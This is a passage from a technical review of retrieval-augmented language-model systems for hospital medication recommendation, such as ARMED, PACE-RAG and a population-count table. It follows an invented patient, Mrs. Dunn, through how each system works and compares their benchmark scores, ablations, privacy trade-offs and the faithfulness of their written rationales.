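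An error in the Assessment can carry over into the Plan. If the generated Assessment listed only "pneumonia, heart failure" for Mrs. Dunn, the second search would be less likely to find patients with kidney disease. MedPlan's prototype lets the doctor edit the Assessment and generate the Plan again with a new search. Mrs. Dunn's doctor could add her falling kidney function and her allergy, but the new Plan could still fail to account for them.

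*MED-COPILOT* describes a system that combines similar cases with 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England. Software splits the guidelines into individual recommendations, extracts the diseases, drugs and procedures they mention, and stores these as a graph with links such as "indication" and "contraindication". A search can then follow a link from a drug to the conditions that rule it out. Users can switch the similar cases and the guidelines on or off separately, so a doctor could compare the answers from each. For Mrs. Dunn, the cases might favor amoxicillin-clavulanate while a guideline warned against penicillins in patients with her allergy.

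Half of the 36,000 cases in this system come from Synthea, a program that simulates patients and their care. The other half are hospital stays from MIMIC-IV that software rewrote as SOAP notes. The drugs in the Synthea records follow the simulator's rules, so those records can't supply the practical experience that is one of the main arguments for using past cases.

### Grouping the evidence and limiting the choices

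ARMED summarizes the retrieved cases before the final model receives them. For each search query, the summary lists the matching patients' diagnoses and prescriptions and counts the drugs that recur. Chung and colleagues group the evidence by query, rather than counting drugs across all the cases, so that each drug stays connected to the conditions for which the search found it.

In Mrs. Dunn's case, a query for pneumonia with heart failure might find patients 1 and 2, and a query for diabetes with kidney disease might find patients 1 and 3. Insulin has a count of two under the diabetes query but only one under the pneumonia query, which correctly suggests that it is for her diabetes. The counts are less useful for choosing an antibiotic, because penicillins have a count of two under the pneumonia query, while levofloxacin, which would suit her better, appears only once, under the diabetes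 query.

ARMED handles the patient's own earlier hospital stays separately. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives the current diagnoses along with the diagnoses and drugs from one earlier stay, and classifies that stay as relevant or not. ARMED then lists the drugs from relevant stays under their own heading in the prompt. If Mrs. Dunn had been in the hospital last year for heart failure and ten years ago for a broken wrist, the model should keep the heart failure stay and drop the wrist stay.

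In a test on 167 patients with earlier visits, this filter kept 342 visits and removed only 6. Its choices seem sensible, because the visits it kept shared an average of 6.62 drug classes with the current recorded prescription, compared with 1.00 for those it removed. But the removals affected only five patients, so the average F1 was almost the same as when ARMED included all recent visits (0.479 against 0.478).

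The filter also accepts or rejects each visit as a whole. Accepting last year's heart failure stay would bring in furosemide and metoprolol, which Mrs. Dunn still needs, but it could also bring in metformin, which she should now stop. ARMED's input does not include eGFR, which would distinguish metformin from the other two drugs.

The final prompt contains the instruction "Select labels only from the provided candidate set", where the labels are drug classes. This addresses the problem that language models sometimes write drug codes that don't exist, which Liu and colleagues found in TreatRAG's output. A valid code can still be the wrong treatment, and both penicillins and quinolones would be valid choices for Mrs. Dunn.

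Chung and colleagues do not specify whether the candidate set holds all 390 drug classes or only those in the retrieved evidence. If it holds only the retrieved ones, the model can't suggest anything that the search missed. In a run without the patients' own history, the retrieved cases contained, on average, 78% of the classes recorded for the current patient. Only 24% of the different classes in those cases were on that patient's list, so at this point the model mainly has to leave drugs out.

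### Drafting a list and then revising it

PACE-RAG splits the work into several calls to the same language model. Huh and colleagues designed it to prevent majority bias by extracting a few relevant drugs from the similar cases before those cases can influence the final list.

First, the model drafts a prescription without any similar cases. It uses the current note or diagnosis list, the patient's most recent drugs, and up to three earlier visits. The model is instructed to start from the existing drugs and change them only for a definite reason.

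PACE-RAG then searches for one or two phrases from the current record, and the model analyzes the cases found for each phrase. It must list only drugs that doctors newly added to treat that problem, ignore drugs that patients were already taking, and return an empty list if the evidence is unclear. For MIMIC-IV, the instructions make an exception for routine hospital drugs such as heparin and laxatives when they consistently accompany the diagnosis.

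This extraction requires information that some of the records lack. A MIMIC-IV diagnosis list and a list of drug orders don't show which drug was for which diagnosis. The orders from a single stay also don't show what the patient was taking before. The model has to fill these gaps from general medical knowledge, even though the prompt restricts it to the text provided.

Huh and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the extracted drugs were clinically connected to the phrases. It accepted 96% for the Parkinson's data and 84% for MIMIC-IV. The test was lenient because the researchers told GPT-4o to accept a drug that treated another of the patient's conditions and to answer "true" when uncertain. The results show that few extracted drugs were plainly out of place, but not that doctors had added the drugs for the reason given.

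The last step that affects the list is the revision. The published prompt has two steps:

1. Keep every current drug. The wording is "NEVER miss or drop a drug from the Active History."
2. Check each remaining drug in the draft. The model may "ONLY add a new drug if it is explicitly listed" among the drugs extracted from similar cases. Otherwise, it removes the drug from the draft.

If H is the set of current drugs, D the draft and T the drugs extracted from similar cases, these rules give

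final list = H ∪ (D ∩ T).

The final list contains all the current drugs, plus any new drug that is both in the draft and among the extracted drugs. The model may add a drug from T that was not in the draft only if the list would otherwise be empty.

These rules could turn a good draft for Mrs. Dunn into a poor prescription. Suppose the draft is exactly what her doctor chose in the first section: levofloxacin, heparin, insulin, furosemide, metoprolol and atorvastatin, with metformin left out. The search uses the phrases "pneumonia" and "heart failure, unspecified", and the model extracts amoxicillin-clavulanate and heparin as the usual additions. The revision then proceeds as follows:

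| Drug | In current drugs (H) | In draft (D) | In extracted drugs (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide, metoprolol, atorvastatin | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Metformin | Yes | No | No | Put back |
| Heparin | No | Yes | Yes | Added |
| Levofloxacin | No | Yes | No | Removed |
| Insulin | No | Yes | No | Removed |
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate | No | No | Yes | Not added |

The rules keep the penicillin off her list, as intended, but also leave her without an antibiotic. They remove insulin because neither search phrase concerned her diabetes, and add metformin back because she was taking it before.

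In the main text of the paper, Huh and colleagues write that PACE-RAG removes a drug when the current record documents an adverse effect or a contraindication. The steps in the published prompt do not include this rule. They remove only new drugs from the draft, so metformin would stay on the list even with the note "stop metformin, eGFR 22" in the record. A model might depart from its instructions and drop the drug anyway, but this cannot be relied on as a safeguard.

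Keeping current drugs by default suits regular clinic visits better than hospital stays. In the MIMIC-IV data, a patient's "current" drugs are the orders from an earlier stay, possibly years before. These could include heparin that the patient needed only while confined to bed.

When a patient has no earlier record, H is empty, so any suggested drug has to come from similar cases. If the search finds no similar cases, the rules remove every drug in the draft.

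When Huh and colleagues removed the prompt's rule about keeping current drugs, agreement with recorded prescriptions hardly changed. This may be because the draft also starts from the current drugs.

### Counts instead of patients

All the designs so far retrieve individual patients. *Tabular Population Priors as Structured Retrieval for EHR Medication Set Prediction* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of counts instead. It is a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, written by a team at Optum AI, part of the American company UnitedHealth Group.

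The table records how often each drug class occurs with each diagnosis in past hospital stays. Let n(d) be the number of stays with diagnosis d, and n(d, a) the number that also include drug class a. The share of stays with the diagnosis that include the class is

p(a | d) = n(d, a) / n(d).

If 2,000 of 10,000 pneumonia stays include a quinolone, the share is 0.20. The table also stores the lift, which is this share divided by the share of all stays that include that drug class. If 8% of all stays include a quinolone, the lift for pneumonia is 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, meaning quinolones are 2.5 times as common in pneumonia stays as in all stays. The system discards pairs of diagnoses and drug classes that rarely occur together, because small counts are unreliable.

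For a new patient, the system looks up every diagnosis, averages the shares for each drug class, and divides the average by that class's share of all stays. With invented numbers for three of the classes Mrs. Dunn needs, the calculation looks like this:

| Drug class | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Average | All stays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulins | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
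| Quinolones | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 1.56 |
| Antithrombotic agents | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.17 |

Antithrombotic agents, which include heparin, have the lowest score even though most patients with her conditions receive them. Dividing by the overall share moves very common drugs down the ranking, which counteracts one source of majority bias. The lower ranking probably does little harm here, because the system passes on the top 30 classes and antithrombotic agents could easily be among them.

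Agarwal and colleagues tested the table inside PACE-RAG. They replaced the similar cases with the ranked classes and left the later stages unchanged. F1 on 1,004 MIMIC-IV stays rose from 0.303 to 0.338. They argue that a few similar patients may be unrepresentative, while the table draws on every past stay with a given diagnosis. The table also presents evidence in the same drug classes the model has to choose from, and a user can check any candidate by looking up its counts there.

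The table treats each diagnosis separately, so it can't show whether doctors choose different antibiotics when a patient with pneumonia also has kidney disease. Patient 3 in the example is such a case, and individual records preserve these combinations. The counts also don't distinguish drugs that doctors started from those they continued, although PACE-RAG's extraction step is meant to extract newly added drugs. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method doesn't account for doses, contraindications or interactions.

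### Other patients' records in the prompt

When a system pastes similar cases into its prompt, it includes other patients' medical records. A hospital that uses an outside company's language model would send that company the records of patients 1, 2 and 3 as well as Mrs. Dunn's with each request for a suggestion. This is one reason many of these systems use small models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

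Chung and colleagues cite privacy requirements and restrictions on outside services as reasons for ARMED's design. They ran it on a single workstation with a 16 GB graphics card, using a model with 8 billion parameters for the final list and one with 3 billion for smaller tasks. Both are far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026. Huh and colleagues also faced hospital rules against using outside commercial language models to translate their Korean clinical notes, so they anonymized the notes and used Google's translation service. Their evaluation prompt for GPT-4o includes the clinical note. The final system can run locally, but developing and testing it involved outside services.

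Running the language model locally is not enough to keep patient notes inside the hospital if other parts of the system are online. Hsu and colleagues run MedPlan's language models on their own server, but they use an embedding model from OpenAI and a reranker from Voyage AI, which the companies normally provide as online services. Unless the hospital has a private arrangement, the system would send the text of its notes to these companies during the search, before the local model runs.

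De-identification reduces the privacy risk, and Garza and colleagues include it in their preprocessing, but an unusual combination of age, diseases and treatments can still identify someone. Privacy also conflicts with one of the main attractions of these systems, because a doctor who traces a suggestion back to an actual earlier case has to read part of another patient's record.

Giving the language model counts instead of patient records avoids most of this privacy risk. In the system by Agarwal and colleagues, the model receives the names of drug classes with rough indications of how common they are, and no past patient's record. *Query, Don’t Train* describes a related method in which a language model writes database queries and receives summary statistics about a population. Very small counts can still reveal something about an individual. Agarwal and colleagues discard rare pairs to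 reduce noise, which should also lower that risk.

### What a written rationale reveals

Several of these systems explain their suggestions in writing. An explanation can help a doctor check a drug against the record, but it may not describe how the system chose the drug.

PACE-RAG writes its explanation after the list is final. In a separate call, the model receives the patient's details, the draft, the evidence from similar cases, a log of the revision and the final list. It is instructed to give a clinical reason for every drug, so it has to justify even a drug that is on the list by mistake.

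In an example from Huh and colleagues, a patient with parkinsonism who has had a stroke was on amantadine at each of the last three visits and now reports that one leg still feels numb. PACE-RAG continues the amantadine. Its explanation cites the patient's stable condition and the drug's effect on parkinsonism, particularly on dyskinesia (involuntary movements), although the notes printed with the example don't mention dyskinesia. The revision rules also require the model to keep every current drug, so amantadine would have stayed on the list even if the patient had been getting worse.

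The revision log is more useful for understanding the choice. It marks each drug as kept, added or removed, so a reader can tell which rule applied. A language model also writes the log, so it can contain mistakes, but ordinary software could check it by comparing the three lists H, D and T. For Mrs. Dunn, the log would show that metformin was "kept" because it was in her history. A doctor could see at once that the system had not considered her kidney function when it kept the drug.

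References to particular cases have a similar limit. Garza and colleagues suggest that an output could cite "Case 2", for example, in support of a drug. A doctor can then confirm that the patient in Case 2 received the drug, but not that the case led the model to suggest it. The *MED-COPILOT* interface highlights important phrases in a similar case in yellow or red. The colors depend on how close a phrase's embedding is to the query's, not on the language model's answer.

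Changing the retrieved cases and running the system again can show whether they affect the drug list. Huh and colleagues replaced PACE-RAG's similar cases with randomly chosen patients, and F1 on MIMIC-IV fell from 47.2% to 44.8%. The choice of cases therefore had some influence, but the small drop suggests that much of each list did not depend on it. A hospital could test a single suggestion similarly by deleting the cited case and checking whether the drug stays on the list.

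## Benchmark comparisons and ablations

TreatRAG, PACE-RAG and ARMED each report a best F1 score between 0.47 and 0.54 on MIMIC-IV. Recommenders trained for this task usually score higher. For patients with an earlier hospital stay, repeating the drug list from their last stay may match the record better than some of these systems.

Researchers run ablations, tests that remove or replace one part of a system, to find out how much the similar patients' records contribute. This section gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1, although some of the papers print them as percentages.

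### Test designs

| System | Test data | Language models | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreatRAG | MIMIC-IV (180,733 patients before the split) | BioGPT, BioMistral-7B, Phi-3-mini, Flan-T5-small | Third-level ATC codes |
| PACE-RAG | MIMIC-IV: 1,094 stays by 391 patients | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | ATC classes, 254 in the test set |
| PACE-RAG | Korean Parkinson's clinic: 767 visits by 64 patients | Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Named drugs, 24 in the test set |
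| ARMED | MIMIC-IV: 1,000 stays by 376 patients | Qwen3-8B, plus five other small models | Third-level ATC classes, 248 in the test set |
| PACE-RAG with a table of counts | MIMIC-IV: 1,004 stays | GPT-4o-mini | ATC classes, 202 in the test set |

All of these studies split their data by patient, so no test patient is also in the retrieval pool. Otherwise, a search for patients like Mrs. Dunn could return another of her own stays, and the model could copy her usual drugs from it. The systems still receive her earlier visits separately, as her history.

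The Parkinson's test used only 64 of the hospital's 947 patients. Huh and colleagues excluded 617 patients whose visit records were incomplete, then drew the test group from the remaining 330.

### Main results

Huh and colleagues and Chung and colleagues each compared several methods on MIMIC-IV, using Qwen3-8B for the first five rows of this table.

| Method | F1, Huh and colleagues | F1, Chung and colleagues |
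|---|---|---|
| Language model with the patient's own history, no similar patients | 0.342 | 0.293 |
| Similar patients in a simple prompt, plus history | – | 0.447 |
| TreatRAG, rebuilt for comparison | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| PACE-RAG | 0.472 | 0.356 |
| ARMED | – | 0.510 |
| Copy of the last drug list | 0.406 | – |
| SafeDrug (trained recommender) | 0.538 | – |
| LEADER (trained recommender) | 0.574 | – |

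The TreatRAG paper reports the largest gain from retrieval. With similar cases in the prompt, BioMistral's F1 rose from about 0.22 to 0.54. However, part of this gain may come from learning the answer format. BioMistral was not trained to produce ATC codes, and 72.8% of the codes it wrote without retrieval did not exist, compared with 32.8% with retrieval. The retrieved cases contain valid codes, so the model can copy the format even from a patient whose treatment is irrelevant.

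The other three models fit this explanation fairly well. BioGPT's share of invalid codes fell from 84.4% to 39.9%, and its F1 rose by 0.20. For Phi-3 and Flan-T5, the share barely changed or fell slightly, and F1 rose by only 0.07. But the choice of cases seems to matter as well as the format. BioMistral's F1 ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the five search methods that Liu and colleagues compared, even though all five give the model examples of valid codes. A test with randomly chosen patients would separate the effect of format from the effect of case choice, but the paper does not include one.

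ARMED's F1 of 0.510 is easier to understand as a count of drug classes. The average stay in its test had 12.6 recorded classes.

| Average per hospital stay | Simple retrieval plus history | ARMED |
|---|---|---|
| Classes suggested | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Suggested and recorded | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Suggested but not recorded | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Recorded but not suggested | 6.1 | 5.5 |

A doctor using ARMED would see a list of about 15 drug classes, half of which the patient's actual doctor did not order. The list would also lack five or six classes that the patient's doctor did order. Some of the unmatched suggestions may have been reasonable alternatives, but these counts don't measure that.

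Chung and colleagues repeated the comparison on MIMIC-III, the older version of the database, with 6,410 stays by 5,000 patients. ARMED again beat simple retrieval, but by 0.025 instead of 0.063. This estimate is more precise because the test set is larger, but it comes from older records and a much smaller retrieval pool.

### Recommenders trained for the task

On MIMIC-IV, PACE-RAG scored below two trained recommenders, SafeDrug (0.538) and LEADER (0.574), which learns partly from a language model's internal representations. A third trained recommender, COGNet, scored only 0.358, so training does not guarantee a better result.

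The comparison uses somewhat different patients and inputs for PACE-RAG and the trained recommenders. Huh and colleagues kept only patients with at least two usable stays when preparing the trained recommenders' data, while PACE-RAG's test includes patients with a single stay. PACE-RAG does much worse when there is no earlier stay, so its disadvantage might shrink if all the systems were tested on the same patients. The trained recommenders also use procedure codes, which PACE-RAG does not receive.

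Lv, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Awaken the Giant*, found an even wider gap between trained recommenders and small language models not trained for the task. They compared 14 existing methods on patients with at least two visits, using 131 drug classes. They also tested GiantMed, their own combination of a trained recommender with a language model.

| Method | F1 on MIMIC-III | F1 on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
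| Qwen3-8B alone | 0.358 | 0.290 |
| Logistic regression | 0.646 | 0.583 |
| SafeDrug | 0.667 | 0.601 |
| MedAlign (trained recommender) | 0.692 | 0.625 |
| GiantMed, using MedAlign | 0.715 | 0.657 |

Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored about twice as high as Qwen3-8B on MIMIC-IV. One reason is that Qwen3-8B suggested too many drug classes, 23.8 per stay when the record had 12.0. Logistic regression learns from thousands of stays how often doctors at this hospital order each class for each diagnosis. A language model that hasn't been trained on these records has to infer these habits from general medical knowledge.

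Retrieved past cases could show a language model local prescribing habits without training. So far, PACE-RAG and ARMED seem to recover only part of what a trained recommender learns. A hospital might still prefer them because they need no retraining when its list of drugs changes.

### Copying the last prescription

Many patients leave a visit with most of the drugs they came in with. A copy-history baseline therefore shows how well a system could score just by repeating the drug list from the last visit.

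On the Parkinson's data, this copying baseline scored 0.801 and PACE-RAG scored 0.808. Such a small difference on 64 patients is weak evidence that PACE-RAG is better. The paper's margins of error come from running the same patients with five random seeds, so they don't show how much the scores might vary with different patients. With Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen3-8B, PACE-RAG scored 0.763, below the baseline.

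On MIMIC-IV, PACE-RAG did better than copying with Qwen3-8B (0.472 against 0.406) and worse with Llama-3.1-8B (0.369). But the copying score on MIMIC-IV probably includes many zeros. A patient's first stay has no earlier list to copy, and 391 of the 1,094 test stays should be first stays, one for each patient. If those all score zero, the average for the other 703 stays is

0.406 × 1,094 / 703 = 0.63.

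Other results in the paper support this estimate. The accuracy figures for continued and stopped drugs imply that doctors continued about 65% of the drugs from the earlier stay. Copying has an overall precision of 0.426, which becomes 0.66 after the same adjustment for first stays, close to that 65%.

An F1 of 0.63 is higher than the 0.546 that ARMED scored for patients with earlier stays in a similar sample of MIMIC-IV. Chung and colleagues did not include a copy-history baseline. Their "History" method, which gives a language model the earlier visits and asks for a new list, is a weaker comparison.

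Asking a language model to revise a copied list can make it match the record less well. Huh and colleagues tested several additions to the copy-history baseline:

| Method | F1, Parkinson's | F1, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last list | 0.801 | 0.406 |
| Copy, then have the language model revise the list | 0.780 | 0.346 |
| Copy, then add drugs from patients who are similar overall | 0.774 | 0.399 |
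| Copy, then add drugs found by searching for single findings | 0.799 | 0.429 |
| PACE-RAG | 0.808 | 0.472 |

The PACE-RAG paper argues from these results that neither copying nor retrieval alone explains the method's score, and that its gains depend on how it combines history, search and extraction. The MIMIC-IV results support this, but on the Parkinson's data all five methods score within 0.034 of each other.

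### Patients without an earlier visit

PACE-RAG almost completely fails on MIMIC-IV patients with no earlier stay. Two studies report separate scores:

| Source and method | Earlier stay | No earlier stay |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues: no similar patients | 0.340 | 0.051 |
| Huh and colleagues: TreatRAG | 0.385 | 0.247 |
| Huh and colleagues: PACE-RAG | 0.563 | 0.048 |
| Chung and colleagues: PACE-RAG | 0.527 | 0.072 |
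| Chung and colleagues: ARMED | 0.546 | 0.451 |

Huh and colleagues do not say which language model they used for their breakdown, but the numbers fit their Llama results better than their Qwen results. They explain that without a history, PACE-RAG loses an important reference and becomes more conservative.

The revision rules make this worse, because without current drugs the final list can contain only drugs that the model extracted from similar cases. But there was little in the draft worth keeping even before revision, since a language model with the same drafting prompt and no similar patients scored just 0.051.

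Class names may partly explain PACE-RAG's low score on first stays. The correct answers in MIMIC-IV are names such as "ACE inhibitors, plain", which appear in the records of a patient's earlier stays. Without those records, a model might write "lisinopril", a drug in that class, and get no credit. TreatRAG's retrieved cases contain the class names, which could explain why it does much better on first stays. ARMED has the model choose from a given set of names. If this explanation is right, PACE-RAG's score on first stays understates its medical knowledge, and listing the valid names in the drafting prompt might fix much of the problem.

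First stays also account for most of ARMED's lead over PACE-RAG. In the test by Chung and colleagues, 624 stays had an earlier one and 376 did not, so the overall scores are

PACE-RAG: 0.624 × 0.527 + 0.376 × 0.072 = 0.356

ARMED: 0.624 × 0.546 + 0.376 × 0.451 = 0.510.

First stays account for about 0.143 of the roughly 0.155 difference (0.376 × (0.451 − 0.072)). The two systems perform nearly equally for patients with an earlier stay.

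### Three different scores for PACE-RAG

PACE-RAG's F1 on MIMIC-IV was 0.472 in its own paper, 0.356 when Chung and colleagues tested it, and 0.303 when Agarwal and colleagues tested it. Both groups ran the code that Huh and colleagues had published.

The language model could account for the lowest score. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, with prompts that the original team had developed for other models. In the original paper, switching from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B lowered F1 from 0.472 to 0.369, so changing the model can have an effect of this size.

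Chung and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model does not explain their score of 0.356. First stays made up slightly more of their test set than of the original one, 37.6% compared with about 35.7%. Applying their scores for later and first stays to the original mix gives 0.643 × 0.527 + 0.357 × 0.072 = 0.364, so this difference explains less than 0.01 of the gap.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.356 runs from 0.312 to 0.397, well below 0.472. The method of averaging does not seem to be the cause either. Chung and colleagues average F1 over stays, and the original paper seems to do the same, since its F1 is lower than the harmonic mean of its average precision and recall.

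The remaining possible explanations are differences in data preparation and code. The three studies started with the same database but ended up with 406, 390 and 342 drug classes in their retrieval or training pools. Agarwal and colleagues used the published preparation code and still got fewer patients and classes than the original paper reports. They also cite the paper under an earlier title, so the two later groups may have used different versions of the code.

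None of the papers identifies the cause, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for comparing PACE-RAG with other systems. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable because the patients and drug classes are the same. Even then, developers may set up a competitor's system less well than their own, which they know better.

### Random and dissimilar patients

The most direct way to test patient-similarity retrieval is to replace the similar patients with unsuitable ones. Huh and colleagues did this with PACE-RAG and also tried unsuitable search phrases.

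| Change to PACE-RAG | F1, Parkinson's | F1, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.808 | 0.472 |
| Low-similarity patients | 0.790 | 0.467 |
| Random patients | 0.791 | 0.448 |
| Search phrase from another patient | 0.797 | 0.451 |
| Generic search phrase, such as "Parkinson's disease" | 0.792 | 0.400 |
| No extraction of relevant drugs from the cases | 0.792 | 0.409 |

On MIMIC-IV, PACE-RAG scores 0.066 higher than copying the last drug list. When it retrieves random patients instead of relevant ones, it still scores 0.042 higher, which is nearly two-thirds of the gain. Choosing relevant patients adds the other 0.024.

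Random patients may help because hospital prescriptions overlap so much. If most patients in the hospital receive heparin and a laxative, most random groups of seven will include both. The model can then add them to Mrs. Dunn's list and usually match her record. A method that suggests the dozen most common drug classes to everyone would be a useful comparison, but the papers on TreatRAG, PACE-RAG and ARMED do not include it.

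A generic search phrase lowered the score to 0.400, a larger drop than random patients caused. This is close to the scores for copying (0.406) and for PACE-RAG without its extraction step (0.409). Perhaps a vague phrase gives the model so little to connect drugs to that it extracts almost none. Under the revision rules, a patient who has earlier drugs would then get much the same list as before.

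Replacing the best matches with low-similarity patients lowered F1 on MIMIC-IV by only 0.005, the result hardest to reconcile with the idea behind these systems. Huh and colleagues conclude that PACE-RAG benefits from cases centered on the patient's clinical features. Their results support a small benefit but give little reason to think close similarity is necessary.

Chung and colleagues compared different ways of searching in ARMED but did not test it with random patients. They measured how many of the recorded classes appeared in the retrieved cases (coverage) and how many of the classes in those cases appeared in the record (evidence precision). They left the patient's own history out of the first three versions.

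| Version of ARMED | F1 | Coverage | Evidence precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the full diagnosis list | 0.418 | 71.7% | 24.1% |
| Always several narrower searches | 0.394 | 63.3% | 26.9% |
| Narrower searches only when the first is weak | 0.442 | 78.3% | 24.4% |
| The same, plus the patient's own history | 0.510 | – | – |

The narrower searches produced the most precise evidence but led to the worst final medication lists. Coverage seems to matter more than precision, perhaps because the model can leave out an irrelevant drug that appears in the evidence but is unlikely to suggest a relevant one that is missing from it.

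The adaptive search improved F1 by 0.024 over a single search. Adding the patient's own history improved it by another 0.069, even though only 624 of the 1,000 patients' stays had any history to add. As with PACE-RAG, a patient's own past prescriptions do much to make the suggestions match the recorded ones.

### Majority bias

A search for patients like Mrs. Dunn, who is allergic to penicillin, might return seven people with pneumonia. Six received amoxicillin-clavulanate, and one, who is also allergic to penicillin, received levofloxacin. A model that follows the majority would ignore the one relevant case and suggest amoxicillin-clavulanate, a penicillin that Mrs. Dunn must not have.

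This mistake barely lowers F1. If the rest of the list is perfect, five of the six suggested classes match the six on record, and her F1 is 10/12, or 0.83. Across many patients, following the majority can even give the highest score. If 86 of 100 similar patients received a penicillin, a system that suggests one for all 100 matches the record for those 86, but for none of the patients with an allergy.

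Huh and colleagues support their claim of majority bias by measuring what share of the drugs in the retrieved cases the current patient also received. For TreatRAG, this share falls as more cases are added. But the measure counts each different drug once, however many patients received it. Each added case can bring in new drugs, so the share would tend to fall even if no drug had a majority. The fall shows that more cases bring in more irrelevant drugs, not that the model follows the most common ones.

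TreatRAG's final lists are better evidence. On the Parkinson's notes, adding similar cases to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's recall from 0.76 to 0.85 but lowered its precision from 0.81 to 0.72. The model suggested more drugs, and a larger share of them were unrecorded, as one would expect if it copied from the cases. But on MIMIC-IV, both precision and recall rose, so over-copying seems to depend on the data. Neither result measures how often a model suggests a drug that the patient's own record rules out.

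PACE-RAG's extraction and revision steps produced a better balance of precision (0.84) and recall (0.82) on the Parkinson's notes. Some of that precision comes from rules that limit changes to a patient's medication by keeping every current drug and accepting few new ones.

### Where retrieval adds value

GiantMed provides some of the strongest evidence that records from similar patients can help. A trained recommender first gives each of the 131 drug classes a probability. GiantMed then sends the classes with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to Qwen3-8B, along with the three past visits whose diagnoses overlap most with the current one. The language model adjusts these probabilities, and GiantMed suggests every class that ends up at 0.5 or more.

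| Method on MIMIC-III | F1 with SafeDrug | F1 with MedAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Trained recommender alone | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| Language model revises, no similar patients | 0.648 | 0.685 |
| Language model revises, with similar patients | 0.687 | 0.715 |

The language model made the lists worse without the similar visits, but with them it improved on a recommender already trained on the same database. Lv and colleagues conclude that language models have difficulty with these uncertain cases without outside clinical context. They did not compare similar visits with random ones, so some of the benefit might come from seeing any real prescriptions. Still, routine habit is least likely to determine whether the uncertain drugs are prescribed, so this is a more demanding test than adding heparin to a list.

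Records of similar patients also worked better than guidelines in PACE-RAG. On the Parkinson's notes, Huh and colleagues got an F1 of 0.810 with similar patients' records, 0.694 with guidelines and 0.801 with both. They suggest that long guideline passages distract the model. The test favors patient records to some extent, because the answers counted as correct are prescriptions from the same hospital. If a guideline led the model to suggest a better drug than the doctor chose, the score would fall.

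The PACE-RAG paper also tests whether the method does better only because it calls the language model several times. For each Parkinson's visit, the model generated up to 12 drafts without retrieval, and the one that best matched the record was kept. It took about 12 drafts to equal PACE-RAG. In practice, nobody could choose the best draft this way because the right answer would be unknown. PACE-RAG takes 3.0 seconds per case, compared with 0.8 for a single draft.

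Retrieval could be useful even without returning individual patients' records. The table of counts by Agarwal and colleagues, which also comes from past stays at the same hospital, raised PACE-RAG's F1 from 0.303 to 0.338. Without a language model, the table scored 0.248, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.223 when given only the current diagnoses and a list of drug classes.

The table might perform better on its own if its ranking did not penalize very common drugs, because a list without routine drugs will miss much of what hospital patients receive.

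The table of counts scored higher than the records of similar patients, both for patients with one or two diagnoses (0.238 against 0.184) and for those with ten or more (0.380 against 0.351). Its lead was smaller in the more complicated group, where individual cases might be expected to work best.

This comparison covers only one language model and one pipeline, and the confidence intervals for the two main scores just meet at 0.321. The system with the table scored 0.338 on the test set but 0.427 on a separate validation set of 1,000 patients, so the choice of test patients can matter more than the choice between counts and cases. PACE-RAG also gains little from close matches, so counts that beat its search might not beat a better search, such as ARMED's.

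### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Huh and colleagues also tested larger Qwen2.5 models without giving them similar patients' records. These scored 0.322 on MIMIC-IV with 14 billion parameters, 0.372 with 32 billion and 0.392 with 72 billion. PACE-RAG with the newer Qwen3-8B scored 0.472, and they conclude that a structured process can make up for a smaller model. But they did not run PACE-RAG on the larger models, so their results don't show whether those models would gain as much from retrieval.

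Newer models do far better on prescribing questions that include detailed patient information. In the multiple-choice benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which uses no retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.452, compared with 0.313 for random guessing. It chose exactly the right set of drugs in 1.4% of questions, barely more than guessing, while GPT-5 did so in 48.7%. The year of release mattered more than size. Qwen3.6-27B had an F1 of 0.717, while the older and larger Qwen2.5-72B had 0.561.

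*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on blood cancer cases in which they had to request test results before recommending treatment. Here too, newer models generally scored higher, although the average score for treatment recommendations was only 58.8%.

Better general medical reasoning may not be enough to predict what one hospital's doctors ordered. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.448 for GPT-5 and 0.649 for logistic regression on MIMIC-III, calculated after pooling the drugs of all patients. GPT-5 probably contains far more medical knowledge than a logistic regression can represent, but it has not learned this hospital's routines, and diagnosis codes give it little to reason about.

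Retrieval may help stronger models less, because a model that already knows the drug classes and the usual treatments would not need cases to supply them. But it may also help them more, because a stronger model could notice useful details in the cases, such as that the only similar patient with Mrs. Dunn's allergy received a different antibiotic. A stronger model would also still not know the hospital's own prescribing habits, which past cases could show.

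Results from the small models don't clearly show whether weaker models gain more. On MIMIC-IV, PACE-RAG raised the scores of Qwen3-8B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B by similar amounts (0.130 and 0.122), but on the Parkinson's notes it raised Qwen's by 0.053 and Llama's by 0.263. ARMED's steps improved on simple retrieval by 0.082 with MedGemma 1.5 4B but by only 0.002 with Ministral 3 8B, which had the best score under simple retrieval.

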